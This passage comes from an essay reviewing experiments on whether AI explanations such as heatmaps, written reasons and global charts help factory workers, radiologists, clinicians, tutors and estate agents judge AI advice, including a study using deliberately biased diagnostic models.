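Only 14% of the boards and X-rays had anything wrong with them, so someone who passed every item would have been right 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a person catches and the share of sound items they pass. Someone who passes everything scores 50%.

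| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory (p = 0.001) and 4.7 points among the radiologists (p = 0.01). These gains are roughly 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations, far above the average of 0.09 that Haag found across many experiments.

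Judging from the factory figures, workers made about 13 mistakes in 200 boards with the score alone and about 3 with the heatmap. The AI alone made 5. Most of the improvement came from workers overruling the AI less often when it was right. They also overruled more of its wrong predictions, 96.9% instead of 86.4%, but there were only five of these, so the gain was about half a board per worker. Workers' ability to tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones, measured by d′, rose from roughly 2.6 to 4.1, so the heatmaps did much more than make them readier to accept advice.

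The radiologists' results look different. They found no more lesions with heatmaps and improved only by raising fewer false alarms, on about 10 of the 43 clear X-rays instead of 14. They followed the AI more often when it was right but overruled it less often when it was wrong, and their d′ rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9. The heatmaps seem mainly to have made them more willing to follow an AI that raised far fewer false alarms than they did.

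Senoner and colleagues argue that heatmaps help experts check a prediction against what they know. This fits the factory task, where a worker could compare the marked component with the same component on the faultless board. The score indicated a possible fault but not its location, and workers had little time to search. A radiologist looking at a marked patch of lung still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion, and she has no image of the same lung without one for comparison.

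Expert knowledge may not have mattered much even in the factory. When the researchers gave the circuit board task to online workers, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the professionals. The task probably mattered more, because anyone can compare two pictures of a component. The score may also have confused people who had no heatmap, since 85 out of 100 sounds good but was meant as a warning.

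### Advice from biased models

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch a faulty model. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states.

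The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps with the predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the predictions changed this accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

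| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. Heatmaps reduced this loss by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat, but clinicians who saw them were still clearly less accurate than they had been without AI.

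The heatmaps did contain signs of the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted features related to age, such as bone density, rather than the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

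To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to know that it marks what the model used, notice that it highlights bones, which are irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that she should ignore the prediction. She still has to diagnose the patient. The factory worker's heatmap was much easier to use because it pointed to where a defect would be visible.

Heatmaps often add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the last increase was not significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or a second look.

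### Does expertise protect people from wrong advice?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied both professionals and the public. It asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right on 10. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar photographs, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a model from 2023. The table shows how the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

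| What the public saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap added | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs added | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons added | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons had the largest effects, both helpful and harmful. They would raise the public's accuracy above what it was with the prediction alone only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

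Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, in which they entered their three most likely diagnoses for photographs of various skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion.

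That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The physicians got so few diagnoses right by themselves that wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. If a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, her accuracy stayed the same even though she had followed bad advice.

For a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed people as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found that a larger share of students than physicians fit this definition. But people who didn't know the answers to the two or three cases the AI got wrong would also fit it, even if they hadn't deferred to the AI.

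Explanations did not make the physicians more accurate either. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points with the prediction alone and 18 points with written reasons, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Tutors reacted to AI advice differently from the public, but not more wisely. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise, for example, recognises a student's effort and not just ability. GPT-4, which was right on 80% of the cases, labelled each case and also gave written reasons, highlighted the relevant words, or did both. Everyone judged 20 cases under each condition.

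| What participants saw | Tutors correct | Others correct | Tutors' time per case | Others' time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 6.7 s | 7.2 s |
| Label | 70.3% | 74.2% | 5.9 s | 6.9 s |
| Label and reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 10.3 s | 11.9 s |
| Label and highlights | 70.7% | 76.2% | 11.1 s | 12.6 s |
| Label, reasons and highlights | 72.9% | 76.8% | 11.9 s | 12.1 s |

Neither written reasons nor highlights significantly improved accuracy. Written reasons made people accept more right advice and more wrong advice, while highlights had no significant effect on either.

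With the label alone, tutors rejected 20.6% of right advice, compared with 13.4% for the online participants. They also accepted less of the wrong advice, 66.0% compared with 75.5%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 for both groups, so the tutors were about as good as the online participants at telling right advice from wrong, but less willing to accept advice of either kind. This lowered their accuracy because the AI was better at the task than they were.

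Chen and colleagues call this a paradox of expertise, but the tutors' expertise is doubtful. The tutors were 22 on average and, without AI, did no better than the online participants. Both groups had just completed the same short training on effective praise. The study shows that people with a professional background can be too sceptical of good advice, but it does not show that real skill makes people worse at using it.

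Doctors with less specialised training may gain more from explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study by Susanne Gaube and others in which doctors received AI advice with the relevant area marked on a chest X-ray. Doctors in internal and emergency medicine became significantly more accurate. Radiologists became more confident, but their slight improvement in accuracy was not significant.

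### Knowing which cases to hand over

An explanation can also change how well professionals think they can do a task themselves. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German estate agents to predict the asking prices of four apartments. The agents could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI without knowing the AI's price.

Before deciding, some agents saw charts showing how each of eight facts about an apartment, such as living space, generally affected the AI's prices (a global explanation). They did not see explanations for the individual apartments they had to price. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the asking price.

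| | No explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' estimate of how often they would be right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| How often they were right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Apartments handed over to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments agents kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Average error on all apartments | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanation made agents less overconfident, mainly by lowering their expectations of themselves. It did not significantly change how accurate they thought the AI was, or help them predict its prices. They handed more apartments over to the AI, and the average error fell by 45%.

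Handing over more apartments accounts for only part of this improvement. If agents without the explanation had handed over 54% of apartments, with the same average errors on those they kept and those they handed over, their overall error would have been about €290,000. Von Zahn and colleagues conclude that the explanation also helped agents choose the right apartments to hand over. To check whether agents had instead learned to price apartments better, the researchers made them decide whether to hand over one apartment before seeing any details of it. The explanation did not improve the predictions of agents who kept that apartment.

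This supports the researchers' account, although a few expensive apartments can strongly affect an average error in euros, and different agents received different apartments. Agents with the explanation still priced too many apartments themselves. If the AI had priced every apartment, the average error would have been €113,524.

The researchers attribute about 23% of the rise in handovers to agents' more realistic confidence. In a separate analysis, they attribute about 31% to greater trust in the AI, which the explanation raised by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Trust did not explain why agents chose better cases to hand over. These estimates, like those from other mediation analyses, depend on assumptions that the researchers cannot fully test with their data.

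A second experiment, with people who worked in finance and insurance, found similar but smaller effects. Participants predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans. The global explanation reduced their overconfidence from 11.8 to 4.2 points and raised the accuracy of people and AI together from 63.2% to 66% (p = 0.042).

Confidence fell most on loans that people usually misjudged, from 67.5% to 61.0%, but it also fell on loans that they usually judged well, from 69.8% to 66.2%. An explanation can therefore make professionals doubt themselves needlessly. Confidence fell mainly among people who said that the AI's approach differed from their own. Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that the contrast drew their attention to things they had overlooked.

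### The cost in time

Even an accurate explanation may not be worth having if it slows down a busy professional. In Chen and colleagues' study, explanations added at least four seconds to each case, an increase of more than 70% over the label alone. But the factory workers and radiologists worked about as fast with heatmaps as without them.

Studies of eye specialists also suggest that explanations do not always slow professionals down. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists screened images for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Adding explanations to the AI's predictions had little effect on their overall accuracy but significantly reduced the time they took to decide. An earlier experiment, *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, found that AI predictions slowed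 down inexperienced ophthalmologists diagnosing a fungal eye infection, and that adding maps of the relevant areas reduced this delay. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines the question for both diagnosis and treatment decisions by ophthalmologists.

These differences may arise because a map saves the time a person would spend searching an image, while written reasons give her more to read. But the highlighted words in the tutoring study took as long as the written reasons, so format is not the only factor. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* compared formats with 22 physicians in a simulated diagnosis task. Decision trees required less mental effort than some other formats, and flowcharts tended to take more effort and time. The study found no significant effect on accuracy, but it was too small to rule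 one out.

### Prepared cases and systems in use

All these experiments used prepared cases, so the researchers knew the right answers and could compare people who saw explanations with people who didn't. But no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers, and the factory workers judged photographs rather than boards about to go to a customer. The estate agents could win a €50 bonus, which is little compared with what a badly priced apartment could cost a client.

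The cases also differed from everyday work. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects and lesions were more common in their experiments than on the job. An inspector who rarely sees a defect may look less carefully at heatmaps, particularly if most of the marked spots are harmless. Radiologists and primary care physicians normally know a patient's history and could use it to question an AI's advice, but in these experiments they had only an image.

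There is much less evidence from systems in use. *From explainability to clinical actionability*, a review of AI for hormonal diseases, concludes that explanations are common but proof that they help in clinical work is rare. *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* finds that most studies do not systematically assess whether clinicians understand explanations or make better decisions with them. The quality of the evidence is also a problem. The review of medical imaging rated only 8 studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and some of those were surveys.

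Observing systems in use can show whether professionals will use the advice at all, which most experiments don't test. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, another review, reports that health services sometimes abandon technically sound tools after introducing them. Clinicians may set advice aside because they cannot understand how the model reached it. But they may also receive too many irrelevant alerts, get the advice too late, or feel that a tool intrudes on their professional judgment. An explanation would do little about those problems. To measure the effect of explanations, researchers would have to introduce the same tool with them in some clinics and without them in others.

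They would also need to follow clinicians long enough to see whether the effect lasts. In a study of clinicians' views, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found that explanations were critical for establishing trust in a new tool but mattered less as clinicians gained experience and learned how useful it was. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw AI predictions for only six patients, and the estate agents priced only four apartments, so both experiments tested people who were still new to the system.
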